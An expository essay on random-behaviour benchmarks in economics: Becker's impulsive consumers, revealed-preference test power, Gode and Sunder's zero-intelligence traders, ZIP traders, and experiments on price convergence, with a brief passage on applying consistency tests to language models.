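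Where budgets bind, they may influence even strong habits. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, connects Becker's argument with a study of 2,100 Philippine households between 2003 and 2006. Owning a mobile phone was associated with a 20 per cent fall in monthly tobacco consumption, apparently because households spent money on the phone that they had been spending on cigarettes. Phone buyers may have differed from other smokers in other ways.

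### Rational consumers who break the law

Rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for the law of demand. For example, a rational household might need 20 portions of food a week and want as many of them as possible to be meat. If bread costs 1 dollar a portion, meat costs 3, and the household has 30 dollars, its best choice is 15 portions of bread and 5 of meat. If bread then rises to 1.50 dollars, 20 portions of bread use up the whole budget, so the household buys no meat and a third more bread than before.

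Economists call such a good a Giffen good. The household is consistent, and if somebody compensated it for the price rise, it would not buy more bread. But the higher price leaves it poorer, so it depends more on the cheap food. Impulsive consumers with the same 30 dollars would also buy 15 portions of bread on average at the old price, but only 10 at the new one. Giffen goods are rare in practice, though in 2008 Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller reported a field experiment in Hunan, China, in which poor households ate less rice when a subsidy made it cheaper.

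A more general difficulty arises when people's incomes come from goods they own and sell, since a price change then makes some people richer and others poorer. Excess demand in such a market is what people want to buy minus what they already own. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a population of perfectly rational consumers could produce almost any continuous excess demand function, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The function only has to depend on relative prices alone, and the excess demands for all goods, valued at those prices, have to add up to zero. Demand for a good may therefore rise with its price over long stretches, and the market may have many equilibria.

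Excess demand is much better behaved when consumers are impulsive. If each owns *a* units of the first good and *b* of the second, each has an income of *pa* + *b* and buys (*pa* + *b*)/(2*p*) units of the first good on average. Average excess demand is therefore *b*/(2*p*) − *a*/2, which always falls as the price rises and is zero only at a price of *b*/*a*. The theorem allows rational people to have any tastes and possessions, while Becker's consumers are all statistically alike. This similarity makes their demand orderly, and their irrationality does not make it less so.

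Werner Hildenbrand instead looked for order in the differences between households. A price rise affects a rational household's purchases *x* in two ways. The household switches to other goods, which can only reduce *x*, and it becomes poorer, which changes *x* by −*x* × d*x*/d*M* for each unit of price. The second effect can be positive, as it is for a Giffen household, whose d*x*/d*M* is negative. Since *x* × d*x*/d*M* is half the rate at which *x*² grows with income, a price rise reduces market demand whenever the average of *x*² over all households would grow if they all became slightly richer. Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that this average does grow if households share the same tastes and higher incomes are always rarer than lower ones.

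This works even for the bread-eaters above. Suppose a whole population shares their tastes and has incomes from 0 to 60 dollars, with higher incomes steadily rarer. When bread rises from 1 dollar to 1.50, households with 30 dollars buy more of it, but the poorest, who spend everything on bread, have to buy less. Average purchases fall from 11.1 portions to 10. Incomes in real countries do not become steadily rarer from zero upwards, so Hildenbrand later replaced that condition with one about how far households' purchases spread out as income rises. He checked the new condition against British and French spending surveys. The proof still uses individual rationality to ensure that the switching effect has the right sign, but it also needs the spread of households, because no assumption about one rational consumer could guarantee that total demand falls when the price rises.

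### The random consumer as a benchmark

If consumers choosing at random can produce downward-sloping demand, market totals are poor evidence that people are rational. A better test is to follow one person through several choices. If someone picks bundle A when B costs less, and later picks B when A costs less, no fixed preferences could explain both choices. The usual test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, checks for such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices.

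The test can miss most random consumers, as the prices above illustrate. Suppose one budget has a price of 2 and an income of 100, and another has a price of 4 and an income of 150. The two budget lines cross at 25 units, and a consumer contradicts themselves only by buying fewer than 25 units on the first line and more than 25 on the second. An impulsive consumer has a one-half chance of doing the first and a one-third chance of doing the second, so the test catches only one in six. If income had stayed at 100, the lines would not have crossed, and every random consumer would have passed.

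In 1982, Hal Varian checked three decades of American consumption data and found no inconsistent choices. But incomes had grown so much that one year's budget line often lay entirely outside the previous year's, and then even random choices would look consistent. In 1987, Stephen Bronars turned Becker's impulsive consumer into a standard way to measure this problem. He repeatedly simulated random choices on the same budgets and calculated the share of simulations that failed the consistency test. That share is the test's power, and when it is low, passing is little evidence of rationality.

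Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that compare rational and random choice as explanations of what people buy. Their later article, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, covers six of these experiments. Economists often grant that people don't consciously maximise utility but say that they choose as if they did. Moscati and Tubaro consider this defence weak and think it has harmed the design of the experiments. Doing better than a random consumer shows that a person's choices have some pattern, but utility maximisation is only one of many patterns that would do better.

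Researchers now give the same tests to language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets between two options. It faced 25 budgets each for decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Twenty-five budgets form 300 pairs, so if many of them cross, a random chooser will almost certainly make at least one contradictory pair of choices. The model's choices were nearly always consistent, more so than those of the human subjects. Its consistency dropped when the researchers worded the prices differently or offered a short list of bundles instead of letting it divide the budget freely.

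A one-line program, much simpler than a language model, can also score highly on such a test. If it always spends half of its budget on each good, its choices never contradict each other. It chooses the same bundles as the maximiser who fits Becker's crowd, but without comparing any of them. A good benchmark for a language model should therefore include both the random consumer and a fixed rule of this sort, which the model might have picked up from economics textbooks.

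The same applies to tests without budgets. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of described outcomes, and looked for cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who decided each pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The rate fell as models grew and was below 1 per cent in the largest, so those models were plainly not choosing at random. But a program that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would produce no cycles, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is responding to what the outcomes mean.

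## Gode and Sunder's random traders and the efficiency of the market

Becker's random consumers faced prices set by others, but Gode and Sunder put equally mindless agents into Smith's double auction, where the traders set prices themselves. The idea came from a university course. After the stock market crash of 1987, the press and most investigators blamed automatic trading programs. Sunder doubted this, because programs that imitated people should produce the same results as people, only faster. To learn more, he started a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and Gode extended his laboratory software so that programs could trade in it.

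The students, mostly MBA candidates, first traded by hand in a market with six buyers and six sellers. One seller, for example, could sell up to six units, the first costing $34 and the second $46. The equilibrium price lay between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. Then each student wrote a program to trade in their place. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded by hand. Prices now started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and moved to the equilibrium range. But they stayed more erratic than before, and the programs made many more bids and asks for each trade.

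The students wanted to compete against Sunder, their teacher, and asked him for a program of his own. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy that picked prices at random, and let twelve copies of it trade with each other. The copies realised about 99 per cent of the possible surplus, as much as the students had. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for errors. They found many, but none that changed the result. When they presented the result at a conference in Arizona, the audience suggested that it might depend on the supply and demand schedules they had used. Their 1993 article, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, covers five sets of schedules.

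### The algorithm

Prices in the simulation run up to 200. A ZI-C seller with a cost of *c* draws its ask from the prices between *c* and 200, and a ZI-C buyer with a value of *v* draws its bid from the prices between 0 and *v*, with every price equally likely. A ZI-U trader draws from the whole range regardless of its value or cost. Neither kind uses past events, other traders' quotes or the size of the possible gain to choose a price. A ZI-C buyer with a value of 120 therefore bids 60 on average, whether the last unit sold for 50 or 110.

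The surveys *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) and *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describe the market in which these traders operate. The computer picks traders at random to make quotes. The highest bid and the lowest ask stand until someone improves on them. When a new quote meets or crosses the best one on the other side, the two traders trade at the older quote's price. All other quotes then lapse, and quoting starts again among those who still have something to trade. A trader with several units must trade them in order, starting with the highest value or the lowest cost. The programs had 30 seconds per period, while the graduate business students in the parallel human experiment had four minutes.

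| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| ZI-U | 78.3% |
| ZI-C | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Duffy reports these averages from the article. Giving random traders the no-loss rule raised average efficiency by 20 percentage points, and replacing them with people lowered it by one. Gode and Sunder concluded that the effect of human motivation and intelligence on efficiency "has a second-order magnitude at best."

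For these markets that seems right, but ZI-C traders left only 1.3 per cent of the surplus unrealised, so even perfect traders could hardly have done better. Any skill the students had could only have shown up in their prices or in how they divided the gains. Ladley describes a measure of how traders divide the gains, called profit dispersion. If trader *i* earns *a*ᵢ and would have earned *π*ᵢ at the competitive equilibrium, the dispersion among *n* traders is √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *π*ᵢ)² / *n*]. It was much higher with ZI-U traders than with ZI-C traders or people. In the human markets it also tended to fall slightly from one period to the next, which did not happen with either kind of program. Since the programs have no memory, this small improvement was probably due to the students' learning.

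The ZI-U figure reflects the supply and demand schedules more than the auction. If traders accept losses and continue until nobody has anything left to trade, the surplus is the sum of all values minus the sum of all costs. In the market of six traders, that was 55 per cent of the maximum. If the extramarginal buyer's value were 1 instead of 4 and the extramarginal seller's cost were 15 instead of 9, the equilibrium would be the same, but the surplus from trading everything would be 19 − 22 = −3, which is worse than not trading at all. The gap of 20 points between ZI-U and ZI-C traders is therefore an average over five particular markets, and an experimenter could make it almost as large as they liked by changing the schedules.

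### Three ways to lose surplus

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder try to explain which rules produce the high efficiency. They trace lost surplus to loss-making trades, missed trades and extramarginal traders displacing intramarginal ones.

Loss-making trades disappear when traders are free to refuse offers and know which ones to refuse. The market's rules let traders refuse, but this does not help a buyer who does not know what the good is worth.

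Trades are missed because a random bid is often lower than a random ask. Suppose the only buyer has a value of 120 and the only seller a cost of 40. Any price in between would suit both, but the buyer bids at random between 0 and 120 and the seller asks at random between 40 and 200. The bid is at least as high as the ask only one time in six, so a sealed-bid auction that gave them a single attempt would usually produce no trade. A double auction lets them keep making offers, so they can still trade without learning from the ones that fail. With a fresh bid and ask in each round, the chance that they have traded is 84 per cent after ten rounds and 99 per cent after 25.

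Displacement is harder to prevent, since a buyer with a low value can get the good and make a profit without breaking any rule. Two rules make it less likely. The first makes quotes binding, so nobody can win a unit with a high bid and then pay less. The second gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask. Suppose the three buyers of the small market, with values of 10, 8 and 4, each make one random bid within the no-loss rule. The buyer with value 10 has the highest bid 57 per cent of the time, the buyer with value 8 37 per cent of the time, and the extramarginal buyer, with value 4, only 7 per cent of the time. If the market chose among them by lot, each would have a one in three chance. The buyers are not trying to outbid one another, but the no-loss rule lets those with higher values bid higher, so the priority rule favours them.

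### How bad displacement can get

Gode and Sunder also worked out the most surplus that can be lost to displacement. Suppose a seller has one unit to sell, which costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a great many others value it at *b*, which is less than 1. Each buyer makes one random bid between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins.

With so many rivals, at least one will almost certainly bid close to *b*. The buyer with value 1 therefore wins only with a bid above *b*, which happens with probability 1 − *b*, and the surplus is then 1. Otherwise a rival wins, and the surplus is *b*. Expected efficiency is

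(1 − *b*) × 1 + *b* × *b* = 1 − *b* + *b*².

Expected efficiency is lowest at *b* = ½, where it is 75 per cent. The expected loss is the probability of displacement, *b*, times the surplus then lost, 1 − *b*. A rival who hardly wants the good would cause a large loss but almost never wins, while one who wants it nearly as much as the best buyer usually wins but causes little loss. The size of the loss and its probability therefore offset each other across the market, even though no bidder weighs the profit from a low bid against the risk of losing the unit, as a clever bidder would.

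Expected efficiency is higher when there are fewer rivals. With *n* rivals, the probability of displacement is *b* × *n*/(*n* + 1), so at *b* = ½ expected efficiency is 87.5 per cent with one rival and 80 per cent with four. The 75 per cent floor also depends on how the buyers randomise. If each drew a number between 0 and 1, squared it and bid that fraction of their value, low bids would be more common and the floor would fall to about 62 per cent, at *b* = ⅓. The 75 per cent figure therefore depends on both the priority rule and evenly spread bids. Traders who regularly bid far below their values could push efficiency below 75 per cent without ever making a loss.

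The double auction adds a seller who also names prices. Suppose this seller draws random asks between 0 and 1, and the best bid and the best ask stand until there is a trade. In a given round, the buyer with value 1 bids more than *b* with probability 1 − *b*. No rival can beat that bid, so this buyer will eventually get the unit. A rival gets it only if the best buyer's bid and the seller's ask are both below *b*, which has probability *b*². In the remaining cases nothing is settled and everyone draws again. The overall probability of displacement is therefore *b*²/(1 − *b* + *b*²), and expected efficiency is

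1 − *b*²(1 − *b*)/(1 − *b* + *b*²).

The minimum is 81 per cent, near *b* = 0.64, which agrees with the floor that Sunder gives for this auction.

| Rivals' value *b* | Drawing lots | Sealed bids from buyers | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.64 | 64% | 77% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The traders are the same in every column and never make a loss, so the differences come from the rules alone. Giving priority to the highest bid produces most of the improvement, and letting the seller make asks adds less. Public quotes also help, because an intramarginal buyer who outbids the rivals keeps the lead. If all quotes lapsed after every round without a trade, the floor would be 79 per cent.

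These calculations also assume that the market collects everyone's quotes before it matches any. At the opposite extreme, a seller might have to deal with whoever bids first, and the best buyer would have no better chance than any other. Markets that match quotes as they arrive fall in between. According to Sunder, they give up some efficiency but find a price faster. The 1993 simulations used this kind of matching and still averaged 98.7 per cent efficiency. This is consistent with the lower floors, which describe a single unit and unlimited rivals with the most damaging possible value. In one of the 1993 markets, 24 units changed hands at equilibrium. The most valuable of them tend to sell early, and most displacement then happens among buyers whose values are close together, so it reduces efficiency only slightly.

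Price priority also explains why a price ceiling can lower efficiency in an auction, even though limits outside the equilibrium range raised it in the random pairs of the six-trader market. In the sealed-bid example with *b* = ½, a ban on bids above 0.6 still leaves room for an equilibrium price between 0.5 and 0.6. But the best buyer now bids between 0 and 0.6 and loses to a rival five times in six instead of half the time. Expected efficiency falls from 75 to 58 per cent because the ceiling removes most of the high bids that distinguished this buyer from the rivals.

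Ceilings of this kind lower both prices and efficiency in human experiments too. Researchers had attributed this to people changing their strategies in response to the ceiling, but Gode and Sunder suggested that people do not adjust their strategies enough. By Ladley's count, random traders reproduced five of seven effects that earlier experiments had found. However, a ceiling has no effect on prices if the experimenter introduces it after a human market has settled. By then the traders have learned the going price, which ZI-C traders cannot do, and no longer need the range of permitted prices to guide them.

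### More markets, more goods and fewer chances

Goods usually pass through several markets before they reach a consumer. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder simulated chains of two, five and ten markets, with producers at one end, consumers at the other and random middlemen in between. As Duffy describes it, middlemen at first had to buy and sell at the same moment, and efficiency stayed close to 100 per cent however long the chain was. When middlemen could hold stocks or sell goods they did not yet have, they traded far more than the equilibrium quantity among themselves, and efficiency fell, especially in long chains. A middleman who has to resell at once can buy only what someone further along is ready to pay for, while one who can hold stock may buy goods that no consumer wants at that price. Nobody had tested this prediction with people when Duffy wrote.

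In all these markets the experimenter fixes each trader's values in advance. Gode, Spear and Sunder removed this restriction in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (2004). Their traders own two goods, and what a trader will give for one depends on how much of both it has. Each trader repeatedly draws a random exchange rate that would leave it better off, and when a bid and an ask cross, the two sides swap a small amount at the midpoint. In all four economies they simulated, trading stopped only when no further swap could benefit both sides, apart from a small error due to the size of the swaps.

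The outcome was efficient but was not the competitive equilibrium. Many divisions of two goods are efficient, and they differ in who gets more. The random rates fell roughly midway between what the two sides would accept at each step, and over 100 runs the final holdings clustered around the point that trading at those midway rates would reach.

For comparison, Gode and colleagues gave 28 people green and red chips and a table showing what each combination was worth to them. Twenty-six ended up better off, one no better off and one worse off. One group averaged 93 per cent of its equilibrium payoff and the other 110 per cent. The people walked around the room and haggled in pairs, as in Chamberlin's classroom, while the programs traded in a double auction. Because both the traders and the rules differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

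Sean Crockett, Stephen Spear and Sunder later asked how much intelligence random traders would need to reach the competitive equilibrium as well. In their model, as Duffy explains it, each trader calculates at the end of a period what its final goods are worth at current prices. If they are worth less than the goods it started with, the trader has in effect subsidised the others, and in the next period it accepts only trades that reduce the subsidy. With this rule, the market reaches the competitive equilibrium with probability 1. When Crockett gave people the same information, nearly all of them found the mutually beneficial trades, but only a few refused to subsidise others, and the group approached equilibrium much more slowly than the programs. Traders in these economies thus needed memory and some arithmetic to reach the competitive equilibrium, although they could trade efficiently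 with very little intelligence.

Under the 1993 rules, all quotes lapse after each trade and every remaining trader draws again. Marco LiCalzi and Paolo Pellizzari removed this feature in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*. If the buyer with value 10 bids 1 and the bid stands, that buyer may never trade. They found that the no-loss rule was then no longer enough for an efficient outcome. They also found that learning raised efficiency sharply when traders could not redraw, but lowered it slightly when they could. Gode and Sunder's finding that intelligence has only a second-order effect therefore depends partly on a rule that gives random traders many attempts. Even without redrawing, the double auction was more efficient than the other sequential procedures LiCalzi and Pellizzari tried, so its advantage does not rest on this rule alone.

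Random traders also do badly when it is hard to tell whether a trade will lose money. Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox studied double auctions in which sellers pay a large cost if they trade at all. Suppose opening a stall costs 30 dollars and the goods cost nothing. A seller who charges 12 dollars gains 6 by selling three units and loses 6 by selling two. Whether 12 dollars is an acceptable price depends on how many buyers are left and how many other sellers have opened stalls. Duffy reports that people realised much less of the surplus here than in ordinary double auctions, and that zero-intelligence traders did significantly worse still. In the 1993 markets, traders could follow the no-loss rule by checking a price against one known number, but the rule is no longer a minimal demand when following it requires a forecast.

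The rule that traders deal with their most valuable units first may also have raised efficiency. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, points out that no double auction requires this rule. She illustrates what it assumes with an example from Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French engineer and economist. A household buys water first for personal needs, then for scrubbing the floors, and only much later for a fountain. Ranking needs and acting on the ranking takes some rationality. Random traders who might buy the fountain water first would be less rational than Gode and Sunder's. But the rule cannot be the main reason for the high efficiency, because Gode and Sunder reported similar results when each trader had only one unit and so had nothing to rank.

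### Who imposes the no-loss rule?

Because the gap between ZI-U and ZI-C traders is so large, it matters where the no-loss rule comes from. Gode and Sunder treated it as "market discipline." According to Tubaro, they reasoned that a trader who deals at a loss could not settle the account, so the market forbids such deals. On this view, ZI-C traders contribute only noise, and the auction accounts for all of the 98.7 per cent efficiency. Gode and Sunder therefore claimed that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary."

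Gjerstad and Shachat reject this reading because a market has reason to limit bids to the money a buyer has brought, but not to the value the buyer places on the good. To enforce a limit based on value, the organisers would have to make sure that nobody arrived with more money than the good was worth to them. They would need to ask buyers for their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it, and buyers could still get around the limit by lying about their values.

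Even in the simulation, the ban on losses is hard to interpret as a budget constraint when a buyer wants several units. Someone who values a first unit at 150 and a second at 90 would presumably have a budget of 240. That budget would permit a bid of 200 for the first unit, at a loss of 50. ZI-C buyers never make such a bid, because the program checks each bid against the value of that particular unit.

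Gjerstad and Shachat instead compare a buyer's position before and after a trade. A buyer who pays *b* for a good worth *v* is no worse off exactly when *b* is no higher than *v*. ZI-C traders therefore do respond to profit, if only in that they never trade at a loss. Since ZI-U traders use the same auction with the same values and costs, the difference between 78.3 and 98.7 per cent efficiency must come from the traders' behaviour.

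This part of the argument is convincing. Gjerstad and Shachat go further and conclude that individual rationality is necessary and sufficient for an efficient outcome. They rely on the 1975 theorem of Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter about the B-process, a procedure of repeated random trading without losses.

When goods come in whole units, it is fairly easy to see why such trading ends in an efficient outcome. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the goods, and if every trade makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the market can never return to an earlier distribution. As long as an improvement is still possible, traders making random proposals have some chance of finding it, and eventually they will. The two-good economies of Gode and colleagues work in much the same way, which makes their efficiency less surprising. Almost any procedure that let the traders keep trading would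 have reached an efficient outcome, though the double auction may have affected which one.

These experiments usually ban resale, which Gjerstad and Shachat overlook when they describe the double auction as a special case of the B-process. A unit that goes to the wrong buyer stays there, so efficiency depends on how rarely such mistakes happen. The no-loss rule alone permits very wasteful pairings, such as one in an example by Tubaro that realises only a third of the possible surplus, but price priority makes them very unlikely.

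Sunder's position has become more modest than the 1993 wording. In 2023 Sunder still likened the no-loss rule to a settlement constraint, but the same chapter assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses," which is a statement about traders. It also describes random choice within the rule as an extremely weak pursuit of self-interest. Sunder's remaining claim is that this weak pursuit can be enough to make a market efficient. Following the no-loss rule, whatever one calls it, is very far from the maximising behaviour that textbooks use to derive efficient markets, and Gjerstad and Shachat's argument does not show otherwise.

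Tubaro takes a position between the two. She agrees that the no-loss rule is not a budget constraint, since it depends on what people want and not only on what they can pay. But she objects that Gjerstad and Shachat bring perfect rationality back in by describing traders with demand curves derived from maximising utility. She notes that Dupuit's consumers never pay more for a thing than it is worth to them, but don't look for the best deal either. Tubaro is right that avoiding losses is different from maximising, but this does little to weaken Gjerstad and Shachat's argument. Its main step only compares a buyer's position before and after a single trade, and that comparison holds whether or not the buyer maximises anything.

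Gode and Sunder's interpretation is most plausible in the laboratory, where a buyer may have no money except what the experimenter will pay for the unit. A buyer in that position who pays 12 dollars for a unit redeemable at 10 cannot settle the account. Something similar may hold for a dealer who lives off reselling and will run out of money after enough bad purchases, but not for a household with a regular salary.

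Experiments can also separate the two limits. In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin gave bidders a starting balance, adjusted it for gains and losses, and excluded anyone whose balance reached zero, but they set no limit based on value. According to Duffy, some people bid more than a good was worth to them, even though they knew its exact value. ZI-C traders can never break the no-loss rule in this way, which may be part of the reason they were slightly more efficient than business students.

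## Markets in which random traders miss the equilibrium price

Gode and Sunder found that their random traders realised about as much surplus as business students, and reported that prices also converged to equilibrium. Whether prices did converge depends on the definition of convergence, and Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) set out two in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*. Gode and Sunder looked within a single trading period, where early trades occurred far from the equilibrium price and the last ones close to it. The stricter definition, which Smith's subjects usually met, requires that after a few periods of unchanged supply and demand, all trades be near equilibrium, including the first in each period.

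ZI-C traders have no memory, so their first trade of the tenth day is as erratic as their first trade of the first day. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely trade prices scattered within a period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for ZI-C traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for learning programs, which use past bids and asks to estimate how likely a price is to succeed. The human figure excludes the first five periods, when people were still learning, but the learning programs' figure includes them.

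A standard deviation measures how much prices vary, not how far they are from equilibrium, so prices could vary little and still settle at the wrong level. Still, it is hard to say that a market has settled when prices vary this much. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a wheat exchange where the first contract of the morning sells for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736, until the last trade happens to fall near equilibrium, and the process starts over the next day.

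### Why prices narrow during the day

Prices drift within a period because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave. Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with a market where the buyers' values are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65, 50 and so on down, and the sellers' costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and so on up. The equilibrium is six trades at a price between 55 and 60. The first trade could take place at any price from 30 to 140. If traders left in exact order, with the highest value and lowest cost going first, the sixth trade would be between a buyer with value 65 and a seller with cost 55, who can only agree on a price between those numbers. Economists call this sequence the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall.

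Random traders follow the path loosely. Over 1,000 simulated periods, their trades averaged 67, with a standard deviation of 23. The last trades of each period averaged 52.6, with a standard deviation of 12. These last trades varied about half as much, but their average was below the equilibrium range, while the average for all trades was above it.

### Predicting the random price

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) argued that Gode and Sunder got prices near equilibrium because of the supply and demand schedules they had chosen. Cliff (2008) explains the reasoning in a lecture, *Market-Based Systems*. One curve shows how often random buyers bid each price, and another shows how often random sellers ask it. Since a trade needs a bid and an ask that cross, Cliff and Bruten took the area where the two curves overlap as the distribution of trade prices. If supply and demand mirror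 each other, the overlap is centred on the equilibrium price. Otherwise, the average trade price should differ from the equilibrium price by a predictable amount.

The overlap is the wrong distribution, however. Othman (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, constructed a market where it implies that a quarter of trades occur at or below a price of 0.25. In more than ten million simulated trades, the share was a fifth. By trying many markets, Othman found a formula that fits. Let *A*(*t*) be the share of asks at or below a price *t*, and *B*(*t*) the share of bids at or below it. The share of first trades at or below *t* is then

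*T*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) / [*A*(*t*) + 1 − *B*(*t*)].

Ruijgrok (2012) proved the formula in *A single-item continuous double auction game*. A short argument also shows why it holds if each quote is equally likely to come from a buyer or a seller. No trade can happen until someone asks *t* or less or bids more than *t*, and eventually someone does. If the low ask comes first, the trade must take place at or below *t*, because trades occur at the older quote's price and any later bid above *t* would accept the low ask. Likewise, the price must be above *t* if the high bid comes first. The formula is therefore the probability that the low ask comes first.

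We can apply it to the market with flat schedules from Smith's work on excess supply, in which two buyers value the good at 18 dollars and four sellers have a cost of 10. The equilibrium price is 10, because the two sellers left without a sale would undercut any higher price. Suppose ZI-C buyers bid between 0 and 18, and ZI-C sellers ask between 10 and a permitted maximum of 20. Then *A*(*t*) = (*t* − 10)/10 and 1 − *B*(*t*) = (18 − *t*)/18 for prices between 10 and 18. Only a fifth of trades fall within a dollar of equilibrium, and the average price is 13.23.

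This market is perfectly efficient, since any two trades produce the full surplus of 16 dollars. But prices don't drift towards equilibrium during the day, because the traders who remain after the first trade are just like the ones who left. Excess supply lowers prices here only if each trader, rather than each side, is equally likely to speak. The sellers' greater numbers then bring the average price down to 12.38 for the first trade and 11.94 for the second.

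The average price also depends heavily on the permitted maximum. If sellers may ask up to 200, as in Gode and Sunder's simulations, and each side is again equally likely to speak, the average price rises to 16.66, although the equilibrium is still 10. The overlap method gives 14 in both cases. By contrast, in Smith's Test 1 with permitted prices from 0 to 4 dollars, buyers and sellers are mirror images, so random trades would average exactly the equilibrium price of $2.00.

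Othman took the error in the overlap method as a reason to reject Cliff and Bruten's argument that the result was built into the market. That seems too strong. Cliff and Bruten got the calculation wrong, but the correct formula also derives the average price from the schedules and the permitted range, and it confirms that random traders can miss the equilibrium price. In Ruijgrok's example with nearly flat demand and prices from 0 to 1, first trades average 0.438, while the equilibrium price is 0.52.

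### Traders that adjust a profit margin

Cliff and Bruten then looked for the least intelligence that would correct the problem, and proposed the ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus") trader. *ZIP60* (Cliff, 2006) describes how it works.

1. Each trader has a profit margin *μ*. A seller with cost *λ* quotes *p* = *λ*(1 + *μ*), and a buyer with value *λ* quotes *p* = *λ*(1 − *μ*).
2. After every quote *q* in the market, the traders compare it with their own price. If *q* led to a trade, sellers whose price was no higher than *q* raise their margins, because they could have got more. Sellers who still have a unit and whose price was at or above *q* lower their margins if another seller accepted *q* as a bid, or if *q* was an ask that no buyer accepted. Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules.
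3. A trader that needs to adjust sets a target price *τ*, which is *q* plus or minus a small random amount, so that it aims slightly past the last quote.
4. It moves part of the way there. With a learning rate *β*, the correction is Δ = *β*(*τ* − *p*). A momentum term *γ* blends this with the previous adjustment, so the new adjustment is *γ* × (old adjustment) + (1 − *γ*) × Δ.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 10 is asking 16, a margin of 60 per cent, when another seller accepts a bid of 12. Ignoring the random amount, the target is 12. With *β* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.5, the correction is 0.3 × (12 − 16) = −1.20, and half of it takes effect at once, so the seller now asks 15.40. If another seller then accepts a bid of 12, the correction is −1.02, the adjustment is 0.5 × (−0.60) + 0.5 × (−1.02) = −0.81, and the ask falls to 14.59.

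In the flat market, two of the four sellers end each day with an unsold unit and keep cutting their margins. They carry the lower margins into the next day, so trading begins closer to 10. ZI-C sellers also fail to sell, but this doesn't affect their later asking prices.

Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP markets were much closer to human markets than ZI-C markets. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), the dispersion of profits around their equilibrium levels in ZIP markets was in some cases about a tenth of that in ZI-C markets. *Time Matters* (2021) recounts that ZIP traders also behaved much like people in all the configurations from Smith's original experiments, including asymmetric ones.

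Calling ZIP traders "minimal" needs some qualification, because a ZIP market has eight parameters, including the ranges from which the traders' learning rates and momentum terms are drawn. Cliff first set these parameters by educated guesswork and later adapted them to particular markets with a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects parameter settings. That outer search therefore accounts for part of the tuned traders' performance.

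The belief-learning traders in Gjerstad and Dickhaut's *Price Formation in Double Auctions* (1995) get near equilibrium by choosing the quote with the highest expected gain. They have no beliefs about anyone else's costs or strategy. Memory also affects how fast traders adapt. In an earlier model by David Easley and John Ledyard, traders set their limits within the range of the previous period's prices, so prices stay in that range for a while after a sudden rise in demand. Gjerstad and Dickhaut's traders use more of the trading record and reach the new equilibrium within a few trades.

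Prices settle in both models, but neither shows how people achieve this. ZIP traders adjust a profit margin, while belief-learning traders estimate probabilities. Both remember public quotes and use them to make better offers.

### Markets in which nobody leaves

In ordinary experiments with people, prices could converge because of the same narrowing that guides ZI-C traders. Brewer, Maria Huang, Brad Nelson and Charles Plott designed a market that removes this narrowing. They ran three sessions, each with sixteen Caltech students and lasting two to three hours without separate trading days. Every student saw a public double auction next to a private screen with offers from the experimenters. A buyer's private screen might offer 140 for a unit, which the buyer could then try to buy for less in the public auction.

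As soon as a student used a private offer, or after two minutes, the software passed the same offer to another student on the same side of the market. The students knew only that new offers might appear at any time. Because offers were passed on in this way, eager buyers and sellers never disappeared from the market, and the supply and demand schedules stayed the same however many trades took place. Random traders therefore effectively faced the same conditions at every trade as at the first trade of the day.

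The experimenters changed the schedules during each session without telling anyone. The table gives average prices for four of the schedules, with standard deviations in brackets. "Early" means the first 100 trades under a schedule, and "late" means the last group of trades they reported, which contained between 38 and 93 trades.

| Equilibrium price | People, early | People, late | Random traders |
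|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | 81.2 (9.2) | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26) |
| 55–60, steeper demand | 85.1 (7.4) | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (41) |
| 80–85 | 114.3 (9.9) | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (41) |
| 205–210 | 183.9 (15.7) | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (32) |

Human traders' prices moved towards the equilibrium and became much less scattered, while the random traders' prices did neither in simulations of about 1.5 million trades per schedule. Brewer and colleagues concluded that the Marshallian path explains why ZI-C prices appear to converge, but not why human traders' prices do.

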